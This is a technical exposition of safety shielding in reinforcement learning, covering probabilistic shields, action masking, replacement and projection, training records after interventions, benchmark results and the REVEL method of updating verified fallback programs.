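A threshold of zero protects the whole run, because no allowed action adds any risk. A positive threshold ε gives a weaker bound. If V is at most ε at the start and the shield uses the safest action whenever no action meets the threshold, the total risk over n steps is at most nε, because each allowed action raises the lowest achievable risk by at most ε on average. To keep the total risk over four steps to at most 0.1, the engineer could set ε = 0.025, but that would block B every time, even though taking it once is acceptable.

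A shield with memory can do better by tracking the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the network would have acted as safely as possible on the paths that chance didn't take. In the four-step example, with a limit of 0.1 for the whole run, this shield allows B once, at any step. It blocks a second B because that would bring the total risk to 0.19. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the network would have taken every risk on those other paths, so it allows B only at the last step, after three safe actions. If the network doesn't randomize its choices, both shields keep the total risk in this example within 0.1.

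### Safety and permissiveness can conflict

The optimistic shield fails when random transitions can lead to different states. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the system moves left or right with equal probability. On each side, one action is safe and the other always leads to an unsafe state. The probability of reaching an unsafe state during the whole run is limited to 0.5.

A network meets the limit if it takes the unsafe action only on the left or only on the right. A maximally permissive shield would have to allow both kinds of network. It would then have to allow the unsafe action on whichever side the system reaches, because one run doesn't show what the network would have done on the other side. The shield would therefore also allow a network that takes the unsafe action on both sides, which always fails.

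Heck and colleagues generalize this example. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield of this kind guarantees the limit and also allows every safe policy. At a limit of 0, the classical shield, which allows no added risk, does both.

The optimistic shield allows every safe policy but does not guarantee that the limit is met, while the pessimistic shield guarantees this but blocks the unsafe action on both sides. A third option is to decide in advance to allow the action only on the left. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. To get closer to such a shield, they start from the classical shield and gradually add choices that the network has made, as long as the worst-case total stays within the limit.

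The shield can be updated offline, from recorded runs, or online, between episodes. Updating it during an episode would break the guarantee, because the shield would then allow the unsafe action on whichever side the system reached.

The table shows results for networks trained for reward without regard to safety. The drone task had 1,859 states and a limit of 0.2, while the power-management task had 797 states and a limit of 0.05. "Allowed" is the share of the network's choices that the shield accepted.

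| Shield | Drone: risk | Drone: allowed | Power: risk | Power: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| classical | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 77.1% |
| per-action threshold | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| built online | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.047 | 83.9% |
| built offline | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.050 | 84.8% |
| built offline, no memory | 0.054 | 23.9% | 0.044 | 84.4% |

The per-action threshold here limits how much an action may increase the risk, and it had no effect in either task. In the drone task, the offline shield used the whole risk limit and accepted three times as many choices as the classical shield. Without memory, it lost most of that advantage, but memory hardly mattered in the power management task. The offline shield needed a million recorded steps from the network, so the online version is more practical when no such record exists.

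*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the conflict by requiring the learner to declare, with every action, how much risk budget each possible next state will receive. The average of these amounts, weighted by probability, may not exceed the current state's budget. In the left-or-right example, the learner could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, since 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5. The learner commits to this split before the side is drawn at random, which gives the shield information that the other shields lack.

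Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, under mild assumptions, a shield with such budgets allows every safe policy and no unsafe one, even if the probabilities are known only as ranges. The budgets make learning harder, because the network must choose them as well as actions, and the state gains a continuous variable.

### A current workflow

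Until recently, using a probabilistic shield meant writing the model in a specialist language and connecting a verification tool to the training code by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, automate much of this with TempestPy, a Python library, and MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The workflow has three steps:

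1. A single command generates a formal model from the grid world, so the model and the simulator agree by construction.
2. The library computes the risk of every action in every state, once, before training begins.
3. A wrapper around the simulator compares these risks with the threshold at each step and gives the learner a list of allowed actions. If no action meets the threshold, it allows only the least risky ones.

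In one experiment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a probability of 0.1 of slipping north or south. Pranger and Könighofer trained the agent with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, averaging five runs of each. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training. In a second experiment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield treated the opponent as an adversary and used a threshold of zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably.

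The two positive thresholds apply to single actions. By the nε bound, a threshold of 0.001 limits the total risk over 100 steps to 10%, but a threshold of 0.01 limits it only to 100%, which is no guarantee. The bound therefore does not guarantee the good results with 0.01, which are evidence only about this grid world and these agents.

Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold on a simulated drone that delivered packages between buildings. Wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5%, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. A threshold of zero forced it to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The two positive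 thresholds also gave faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or a threshold of zero, so accepting a small risk can help a lot when avoiding it requires a long detour.

### The size of the state space

Each additional variable multiplies the number of states, as with the grid of obstacle positions. TempestPy stores every state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer say this restricts it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues say that the best methods handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more.

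The most effective way to shrink the model is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, for example, the remaining dots affect the reward but not whether Pac-Man collides with a ghost. With 40 dots, the full model has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) states for each arrangement of the characters, while the safety model needs only one. Jansen and colleagues report that their safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

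Another remedy is to calculate risks only for states that the system may soon reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, do this between the agent's decisions, for instance while a robot travels along a corridor towards a junction. This suits large or changing environments, but the calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so the agent must be able to wait. The calculation also covers only a fixed number of steps, and the agent can still enter a state where every action is dangerous.

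Continuous systems are harder because the engineer must first divide each variable into intervals. With ten intervals per variable, the eight-car platoon's 16 variables would produce 10¹⁶ states, and intervals that wide would make the shield conservative for the same reason as the tank's ten-litre bands. But Zhu and colleagues' polynomial method verified a program for that platoon within 20 minutes. Finite shields therefore better suit systems with few variables or discrete choices, such as valves and routes through a grid.

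## Training the network while the shield can overrule it

A learning algorithm trains a network on recorded transitions, each of which holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A shield controls which actions reach the system, and therefore which transitions the network can learn from. It can do this by masking, replacement or projection. With replacement and projection, the engineer must also decide what to record when the shield changes an action.

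### Masking, replacement and projection

Consider again the train that travels at 20 m/s with 120 m left. Suppose the network may now choose any acceleration a between −2 and 1 m/s² for the next second. To cover that second and then stop under full braking, the train needs

120 + 10.5a + a²/4

metres. This is at most 120 only if a ≤ 0, so the safe actions run from −2 to 0. The network prefers 0.5.

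Masking removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. If there are only a few actions, the shield sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescales the others. For example, if the network gives accelerating 60%, keeping speed 30% and braking 10%, and accelerating is unsafe, the probabilities become 75% for keeping speed and 25% for braking. Q-learning must also consider only the actions that are safe in the next state when it estimates that state's value. Pranger and Könighofer's wrapper, which gives the learner a list of allowed actions, is a mask.

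A continuous range is harder to mask. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) propose squeezing the network's whole range into a smaller safe range, which must have the same centre. The train's full range is centred on −0.5, so the largest suitable safe range runs from −1 to 0, and the preferred 0.5 becomes −0.17. The train can then no longer brake harder than 1 m/s². If −0.5 itself were unsafe, no suitable range would exist. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only some environments.

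Replacement lets the network choose an action, then substitutes a safe one if that choice is unsafe. Here, the fallback program would brake at 2 m/s². If the shield has the whole safe range, it can instead pick a random action from it, giving an average acceleration of −1 m/s² in this example.

Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, which here is 0. The train keeps its speed, and one second later it has exactly the 100 m it needs to stop, so full braking is the only safe action. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their experiments that projecting onto the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step. Rounding errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the shield still needed a fallback.

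The three methods also change what the network explores. If its proposals were spread evenly over the full range, a third of them would be unsafe. Projection would turn those into 0, the fallback program would turn them into full braking, and random replacement would spread them over the safe range.

### What to record after an intervention

Suppose the network receives a reward of 1 for every metre the train covers. The network proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², but the shield brakes at 2 m/s² instead. One second later, the train is travelling at 18 m/s with 101 m left, and the reward for the step is 19. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step. The penalty of 5 is an example value.

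| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| proposed action | accelerate | 19 |
| proposed action with penalty | accelerate | 14 |
| executed action | brake | 19 |
| both | accelerate; brake | 14; 19 |

The record in the first row lists the result of braking as the result of accelerating. It shows the train slowing to 18 m/s and still able to stop. If the train had accelerated, it would have reached 21 m/s with 99.5 m left and overrun the stopping point. The learner's data now show the same result for both actions in this state, so they don't train it to stop proposing the unsafe one.

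The record correctly describes the train and shield together, since proposing acceleration in this state does lead to braking, though it is wrong about the train alone. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems also converge with a shield. Their argument requires the shield's replacement rule to stay the same and the learner to observe any memory the shield has, such as how long a valve must stay open.

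Recording the executed action captures the physics accurately but gives the network no information about the rejected proposal. If accelerating earns a high reward at 140 m, where it is safe, the network may generalize and keep proposing it at 120 m. A penalty directly discourages the proposal. Hamilton and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, discuss another option from the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which the learner stores the executed action together with a simulated result of the rejected one. The network can then learn what the unsafe action would have done without executing it.

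Penalties have the drawback of changing the goal. A network that adds random noise to its actions will sometimes cross the limit by accident, so it earns more reward by staying well away from it. If the shield is conservative, the network is also penalized for actions that would have been safe. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The penalized agents settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent to find the best path had no penalty and submitted a ranking of three actions at each step. The shield executed the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent could update its estimates for several actions at once.

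### Why the algorithm matters

An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions the current network chose. PPO, the most common example, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, TD3 and DQN, estimate the return of an action in a state and can learn from actions that another controller chose.

Recording the executed action therefore suits off-policy algorithms better. Suppose a PPO network draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The update shifts the mean in proportion to (a − mean)/variance, where a is the recorded action. This factor is 2 or −2 for an action one standard deviation from the mean, but −10 for the shield's action of −2. The shield's action shifts the mean five times as strongly as a typical action, even though the network would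 almost never have chosen it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, recommends training the critic, which estimates returns, on the executed action. This advice fits off-policy critics, which take an action as input. PPO's critic estimates only the value of states, so the advice does not determine which action PPO's policy update should use.

### When different proposals have the same result

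Projection can also turn different proposals into the same action. Proposals of 0.1 and 1 both become 0, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A critic that has learned the returns correctly gives both proposals the same value, so the network can't learn from it that 0.1 is closer to safe than 1. In the paper's quadrotor illustration, the network's proposals never reached the safe set, and even after projection they would have missed the best safe action.

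A fallback program that always brakes causes even more aliasing, because every unsafe proposal leads to the same action. A constant penalty separates safe from unsafe proposals but doesn't distinguish between unsafe ones. A penalty that grows with the squared size of the correction also shows the network which way to move its proposals. With a weight of 5, the penalty is 0.05 for a correction of 0.1 and 5 for a correction of 1. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none, including on real quadrotors.

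They also compare making the projection part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, with making it the last layer of the network, so that the algorithm differentiates through it. The best achievable return is the same either way. For on-policy algorithms that learn only the value of states, such as A2C, a relative of PPO, the updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the network. With suitable penalties, however, projecting inside the network matched or outperformed projecting in the environment.

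*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain projection severely slowed learning in algorithms that differentiate through the simulator. Adding a term that discouraged unsafe proposals brought their performance level with unshielded training.

### A benchmark of the options

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and discrete actions) and ten random seeds for each. All methods used the same precomputed invariant, and none violated the safety requirement. On the pendulum, most combinations reached nearly the same reward.

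The differences are clearer for the quadrotor. The table gives results for the trained networks with the shield on. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps where the shield intervened. "Replacement" here means a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Record | Replacement: reward | Replacement: interventions | Projection: reward | Projection: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
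| PPO, continuous | proposed | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, continuous | proposed with penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.33 | 44% |
| PPO, continuous | executed | −0.43 | 86% | −0.44 | 68% |
| TD3 | proposed | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| TD3 | proposed with penalty | −0.21 | 13% | −0.22 | 26% |
| TD3 | executed | −0.18 | 7% | −0.21 | 28% |
| SAC | proposed | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |
| SAC | proposed with penalty | −0.15 | 5% | −0.19 | 49% |
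| SAC | executed | −0.15 | 5% | −0.19 | 49% |

With PPO, recording the executed action was clearly a mistake, because the shield ended up acting in most steps. With TD3 and SAC, it hardly mattered which action was recorded. Replacement needed far fewer interventions than projection in all but one row and usually earned more reward. Masking was less consistent, earning −0.16 with TD3, better than any other method, but only −0.43 with continuous PPO.

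For a verified fallback program, the relevant runs are those in which a safe controller supplied the replacement action:

| Algorithm | No penalty: reward | No penalty: interventions | Penalty: reward | Penalty: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.27 | 27% | −0.31 | 8% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 | 41% | −0.19 | 1% |
| TD3 | −0.26 | 5% | −0.20 | 5% |
| SAC | −0.21 | 17% | −0.17 | 4% |

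A constant penalty reduced interventions for three of the four algorithms and improved the reward for three. The reward fell only with continuous PPO, and the drop was well within the variation between runs. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty by default and using the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

Jin and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that replacement performs best. But its main runs used random safe actions, which require computing the whole safe set. With a penalty, random actions earned more than the safe controller for three of the four algorithms above. Krasowski and colleagues also cite an experiment on energy systems in which a fallback controller did better than random actions, so which of the two works better remains open. In both of their own tasks, the goal was to hold a machine steady, which also keeps it safe. A penalty could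 do more harm in tasks where safety and reward conflict.

### Training spacecraft with and without a shield

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published comparisons and found that some gave the shielded agents easier starting states or better-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these advantages.

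In their own study, they trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, ten per configuration, on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They tested each finished agent 100 times each with the shield on and off. In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. A speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer keeps the approach controllable. The table gives averages per episode for PPO in two dimensions, with a shield that looked up a precomputed safe set and switched to a backup controller.

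| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Interventions, shield on | Steps in violation, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| no shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| shield, proposed action | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| shield, proposed action with penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| shield, executed action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

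A penalty of only 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, cut interventions from 242 to about one per episode. PPO again did very badly when the executed action was recorded. Those agents never docked, and the shield intervened in almost every step. Their violation count of 18 is low only because their unshielded episodes ended after 18 steps.

The choice of algorithm also matters in the pendulum task. PPO agents that learned from executed actions needed 28 interventions per 200-step episode. Without the shield, they left the safe range after 65 steps on average. The corresponding SAC agents needed almost no interventions and kept the pendulum upright without the shield. The PPO pendulum runs used a discount factor of 0, so they counted only immediate rewards, but the docking runs used a nonzero discount factor and failed in the same way.

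Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO benefits more from a shield than SAC does. The evidence is thin, because SAC hardly ever docked under any configuration in the main two-dimensional comparison, and they note that the task's rewards were chosen with PPO in mind. Their comparison of shields is more useful. Switching to a backup controller at the last moment gave better results in the long run than making minimal corrections, which agrees with Krasowski and colleagues' preference for replacement. Shields with a precomputed safe set also gave more consistent training than shields that simulated the backup controller.

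If training is in a simulator and doesn't need to be safe, a shield may be unnecessary. Across all of Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, training without a shield and penalizing violations most reliably produced an agent that behaved well without a shield.

### Does the network come to depend on the shield?

An agent depends on its shield if it performs well with the shield on and badly with it off. In Hamilton and colleagues' study, the clearest case involved a shield that simulated the backup controller. PPO agents trained under this shield without a penalty docked in 92% of two-dimensional tests with the shield on but in only 34% with it off. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty docked about equally often with the shield on (89%) and off (92%). Whether agents in the same configuration became dependent varied with the random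 seed.

A shielded network never experiences what its unsafe actions would do, but this can't fully explain why it comes to depend on the shield. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns of this missing experience and suggests lifting the shield gradually as the network becomes safe. In the docking table above, however, agents trained with neither shield nor penalty had experienced plenty of violations and still broke the speed limit in about half of their unshielded steps, compared with two thirds for agents trained with a shield and no penalty. The reward gave neither group any reason to respect the limit. On the pendulum, where staying upright earns the reward, PPO agents that recorded their proposed actions showed no dependence even without a penalty.

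In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the networks choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Removing both the shield and the penalty for interventions from training shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 s on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 s on a cartpole. Because both were removed together, the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the shield alone.

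A network's dependence on the shield is harmless as long as the shield stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network can train without information about the shield and still reach the same long-run performance as one that takes the safety constraints into account. The result applies to the network and shield together, and it does not cover how long training takes. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to remain active after training, whether or not training uses penalties, because nothing guarantees that the final network avoids unsafe actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore evaluates agents by their performance with the shield on.

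*RECREG* changes the update rule to account for safety, rather than letting the network treat the shield's replacement of its actions as part of the environment. This matters most when safety and reward conflict. In REVEL, Anderson and colleagues instead bound the bias that a shield introduces into the network's gradient.

Lifting the shield gradually during training may produce a network that needs fewer corrections. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine it gives up the hard safety guarantee while the engineer is still finding out whether the network acts safely without the shield.

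### Signs of trouble during training

The easiest warning sign to watch for is an intervention rate that does not fall. In one variant of the pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the interval between actions was fixed and the shield acted in 80.6% of steps, so the system had in effect become an ordinary linear controller. If the rate stays high, the engineer should first check what the algorithm records, then try a penalty. A conservative shield can also keep the rate high, and simulating the rejected actions will show whether that is the cause.

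The size of the corrections matters too. If the network keeps proposing actions far outside the safe set, aliasing is a likely cause, and a penalty that grows with the correction may help. Rapid switching between the network and the fallback program is another warning sign, since each can undo the other's actions. A falling correction rate is a good sign only if the reward doesn't fall with it, because a penalty can also teach the network to stay far from any limit. A low reward may also be partly due to the fallback program's actions rather than poor learning.

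The most direct test is to run the network in a simulator with the shield on and then off, from the same starting states and with several random seeds, and to count violations as well as successes. In the docking table, the agents that trained with a shield and recorded their proposed actions without a penalty docked almost equally often either way (85% and 83%), but they broke the speed limit in about two thirds of their unshielded steps.

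Even a very low intervention rate does not justify removing the shield. Hamilton and colleagues trained SAC agents on the pendulum with a shield and no penalty, and the shield intervened only 37 times in 1,000 test episodes. With the shield off, the agents' average episode lasted 199.8 of 200 steps. The reported spread is consistent with one episode failing after about seven steps and the other 999 running to the end.

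## Updating the verified program while the network learns

Most of the shields described so far are static, so they block the same actions at the end of training as at the start. A network under a static shield never visits states outside the invariant φ, so it can't learn the best way to do a task if that way leads through such states. REVEL, the system of Anderson and colleagues, starts with a crude verified program and replaces it several times during training with another verified program that is closer to what the network has learned.

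Consider a trolley on a rail with a buffer 1 m to either side of the centre. In each time step the controller moves the trolley by a metres, and a disturbance d shifts it by up to another 0.1 m in either direction:

x′ = x + a + d.

The trolley starts within 0.2 m of the centre and earns more reward the further right it is. The first fallback program, g₁(x) = −0.5x, halves the trolley's distance to the centre. From 0.2 m away it moves the trolley to 0.1 m, and the disturbance can add 0.1 m, so under g₁ the trolley never leaves the interval φ₁ from −0.2 to 0.2 m. The monitor therefore accepts only actions that would bring the trolley within 0.1 m of the centre if there were no disturbance. Under this shield the trolley never gets past 0.2 m, although the next 0.8 m of rail is also safe.

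g₁ would in fact be safe from anywhere on the rail. But the verifier Anderson describes follows the starting states forward in time, and it can stop as soon as it finds a set that the program never leaves. The invariant then covers little more than the states the program would visit by itself, so a program that visits more rewarding states has a more useful invariant.

### Lift, update and project

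Reinforcement learning cannot easily improve such a program directly, because the usual algorithms follow a gradient and a program with if-then branches may not have one. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) got around this with a method called PROPEL, which improves a policy that has a neural part, finds a program that imitates the result, and starts again from that program. They point out that imitating a network only after it is finished, as Zhu and colleagues do, can produce a program that performs far worse than the network.

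This is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method that takes a gradient step in a large space and then moves to the nearest point in a smaller, permitted one. PROPEL adds the outputs of the program and the network together and takes no account of safety. REVEL replaces the sum with a shielded policy and repeats three steps:

1. Lift: train a neural network to imitate the current fallback program.
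2. Update: improve the network by reinforcement learning under the current shield. The program and its invariant stay the same.
3. Project: find a verified program that resembles the improved policy, compute its invariant, and use both as the next shield.

Suppose the trolley's network has learned to head right and now proposes moving to 0.3 m from any position. The monitor rejects this, so g₁ acts instead. Anderson's pseudocode fits the new program to the network's proposals, including rejected ones, so the projection can produce g₂(x) = 0.3 − x. This program takes the trolley between 0.2 and 0.4 m and keeps it there. Its invariant φ₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.4 m, and the monitor now accepts any target between −0.1 and 0.3 m. Further cycles can move the limit towards the buffer.

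Progress comes from proposals that the old shield rejected but the verifier later found to be safe. A perfect copy of the shielded policy would not have helped, because that policy never leaves the old invariant.

### Programs made of linear pieces

REVEL's programs are chains of if-then rules. Each condition is a set of linear inequalities that defines a region of the state space, and each action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. These programs are simple enough to verify, and with enough rules they can approximate a nonlinear policy fairly closely.

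The projection step begins with the current program and refines it in rounds. In each round, REVEL uses a heuristic to pick one piece of the program, cuts that piece's region in two with a sampled plane, and fits a separate rule on each side. If the new program is closer to the network than the best one so far, REVEL keeps it. After a fixed number of rounds, REVEL computes an invariant for the best program, which is still the current one if no cut brought an improvement.

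For the trolley, a cut at x = 0 would let a program move fast on the left half of the rail and slowly on the right, which a single linear rule can't do.

### Verifying a box of programs around each step

Each new rule has to be safe as well as similar to the network. Computing all the safe parameter values in advance is intractable, so REVEL verifies only those that the next step of imitation might reach:

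1. Draw a box around the current parameters that contains every possible result of the next gradient step.
2. Search the box for an unsafe program. If there is one, trim the box to exclude it, and continue until the verifier can prove the whole box safe.
3. Take a gradient step that makes the rule more like the network. If the step leads out of the box, move the parameters back to the nearest point inside.
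4. Draw a new box around the new parameters and repeat.

When the verifier can prove the full box safe, the safety requirement doesn't restrict that step. Each box is small, but successive boxes form a narrow path through the parameter space, so a rule can end up far from where it began.

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which proves properties of a whole set of states at once by enclosing the set in a simple shape, such as a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The shape must contain every reachable state, but it may contain others.

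In the trolley example, the rule −kx + c has two parameters, and g₁ corresponds to k = 0.5 and c = 0. Suppose a gradient step changes each by at most 0.1. The box then covers k from 0.4 to 0.6 and c from −0.1 to 0.1. The next position is

x′ = (1 − k)x + c + d.

If x is within 0.5 m of the centre, the first term is at most 0.3 in size, and c and d are at most 0.1 each, so the next position is also within 0.5 m. This one calculation proves that all of the infinitely many programs in the box keep the trolley away from the buffers.

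The order of the arithmetic matters because a verifier that bounds x and kx separately treats the two x's as independent. It adds 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.8, and the other two terms bring the total to 1.0. Its interval grows at every step until it extends past the buffers, so the proof fails even though every program in the box is safe.

REVEL has to trim the box near the buffers. The box around k = 1 and c = 0.75 includes the program with k = 0.9 and c = 0.85, which can push the trolley past 1 m. If REVEL cuts the box off at c = 0.8, every remaining program is safe. An imitation step that would have reached c = 0.84 then stops at c = 0.8.

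### Replacing one shield with another

At every moment of training, the acting policy consists of a network, a verified program and that program's invariant. The earlier proof holds for any network, so it still holds if the lift step produces a poor imitation of the program.

When one shield replaces another, the program and the invariant must change together. If the monitor kept φ₁ while g₂ became the fallback, g₂ could move the trolley from the centre to 0.4 m, well outside φ₁.

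The new invariant must also contain the system's state at the time of the change. This always holds between episodes, because every invariant contains all the starting states, but it can fail in the middle of an episode. For example, the trolley may be at 0.4 m under φ₂, outside a new invariant that runs from −0.2 to 0.3 m. The invariant can shrink in places because REVEL chooses the new program for its resemblance to the network, not for the size of its invariant. This is harmless if the change is made between episodes.

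The bounded-time proofs in REVEL's experiments guarantee only that, from any state in φ, the program avoids the unsafe states for T steps. The program may therefore leave φ after a single step, which breaks the third condition on an invariant. An episode is still safe if it lasts no more than T steps, because each action the monitor accepts leads to a state in φ, and the proof covers the program for T steps from there. If the monitor then rejects an action, the program continues a run that the proof covers.

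### A bound on the cost of the programs

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, meaning the extra cost that a learner incurs compared with the best available choice. Let J(g) be the expected cost of program g (its expected return with the sign reversed), let g₁, …, g_T be the programs from T cycles, and let g* be the best safe program in the class. Here T counts cycles, not time steps. On average over the cycles, J(g_t) exceeds J(g*) by at most a constant times

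σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates. Noisy estimates matter less as the number of cycles grows.
- ε is the error of the projection, since the program found may not be the closest safe one.
- β is the bias of the gradient estimates that comes from sampling.
- ζ is an upper limit on the probability of an intervention at any step, and L measures how quickly the gradient of the cost can change.

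With σ = 1 and ε = 0, the first term falls from 0.45 after five cycles to 0.22 after twenty. If ε = 0.05, it never falls below 0.22. The other terms don't shrink with more cycles.

The shield introduces the last term. When the fallback program acts, the action doesn't depend on the network's weights, so that step contributes nothing to the gradient. Let Z be 1 when the network acts and 0 when the shield intervenes, and let X be the step's contribution to the gradient of the whole policy. REVEL uses the average of ZX instead of the average of X, so its error is the average of (1 − Z)X. If X is never larger than some M, the error is at most Mζ. For example, if the shield overrules the network in 10% of steps, the error is at most 0.1M.

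Anderson's printed proof instead bounds a covariance by a constant that doesn't depend on ζ, then drops this constant from the final result. It therefore doesn't establish a term proportional to ζ. The direct calculation above repairs the argument, since Anderson already argues in the same proof that X is bounded.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the cost is convex, so the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. This assumption fails in obstacle2, one of REVEL's benchmarks, where a robot has to travel from the lower left to the upper right with a forbidden box in between. The robot can go up and then right, or right and then up, but the average of the two moves is a diagonal that leads into the box. The shield would stop the robot before it got there, but the averaged policy would still do worse than either original.

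This assumption is important because errors accumulate from one round to the next in similar analyses without it, as explained by Verma and colleagues, who proved the general form of the bound.

The theorem also assumes that the policies form a bounded vector space. This is contradictory, because a vector space contains every multiple of each policy, and the multiples of a nonzero policy eventually exceed any bound. Assuming a bounded convex set instead would avoid the contradiction. PROPEL's policies, which are sums of a program and a network, fit this assumption reasonably well. REVEL's switching policies do not, because the average of two shielded policies need not have the form of a shielded policy.

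Even if every assumption held, the bound would only compare the programs' average cost with that of the best program. The engineer deploys the final network together with its shield, and the bound doesn't show that this network is close to the best possible network or that the invariant grows. The bound is best read as an explanation of why frequent interventions slow learning, and safety doesn't depend on the bound or its assumptions.

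### The ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks. In mountain-car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill without going over the hill behind it. Four road tasks require a car to reach a position without exceeding a speed limit, in one or two dimensions and with or without noise. In obstacle, obstacle2 and car-racing, a robot must avoid a forbidden region. The other two are a pendulum with a limit on its angular velocity and an adaptive cruise control task (acc).

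The hand-written worst-case models were piecewise linear. Most training runs lasted 100,000 steps, though the robots' runs lasted up to 400,000, and REVEL built five new shields at even intervals. All results come from five random seeds. The table shows REVEL's training time and the two baselines' average violations per run. CPO stands for Constrained Policy Optimization.

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Network updates (s) | Shield updates (s) | Share of time on shields |
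|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% |
| road | 0 | 0 | 954 | 9,401 | 90.8% |
| road-2d | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 | 19,492 | 95.1% |
| noisy-road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 | 12,793 | 93.0% |
| noisy-road-2d | 107.4 | 0 | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% |
| obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% |
| obstacle2 | 96.0 | 118.6 | 4,365 | 21,661 | 83.2% |
| pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906.0 | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% |
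| acc | 4.0 | 673.0 | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% |
| car-racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% |

REVEL's proofs rule out violations in all ten tasks. On the pendulum, Constrained Policy Optimization violated the limit about once every ten steps and DDPG about once every thousand.

REVEL outperformed a static version of itself, which kept the first shield throughout, on four of the ten tasks, with large differences on noisy-road and mountain-car. Updating the shield had no reported advantage on the other six tasks. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks and beat Constrained Policy Optimization on four.

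Sample runs show where the updates help. In obstacle2, the robot with the static shield turns sharply where the fallback program takes over, while REVEL's robot follows a smoother path around the box. In the cruise control task, the car with the static shield slows earlier than necessary. REVEL's car closes the gap faster and brakes later without crashing.

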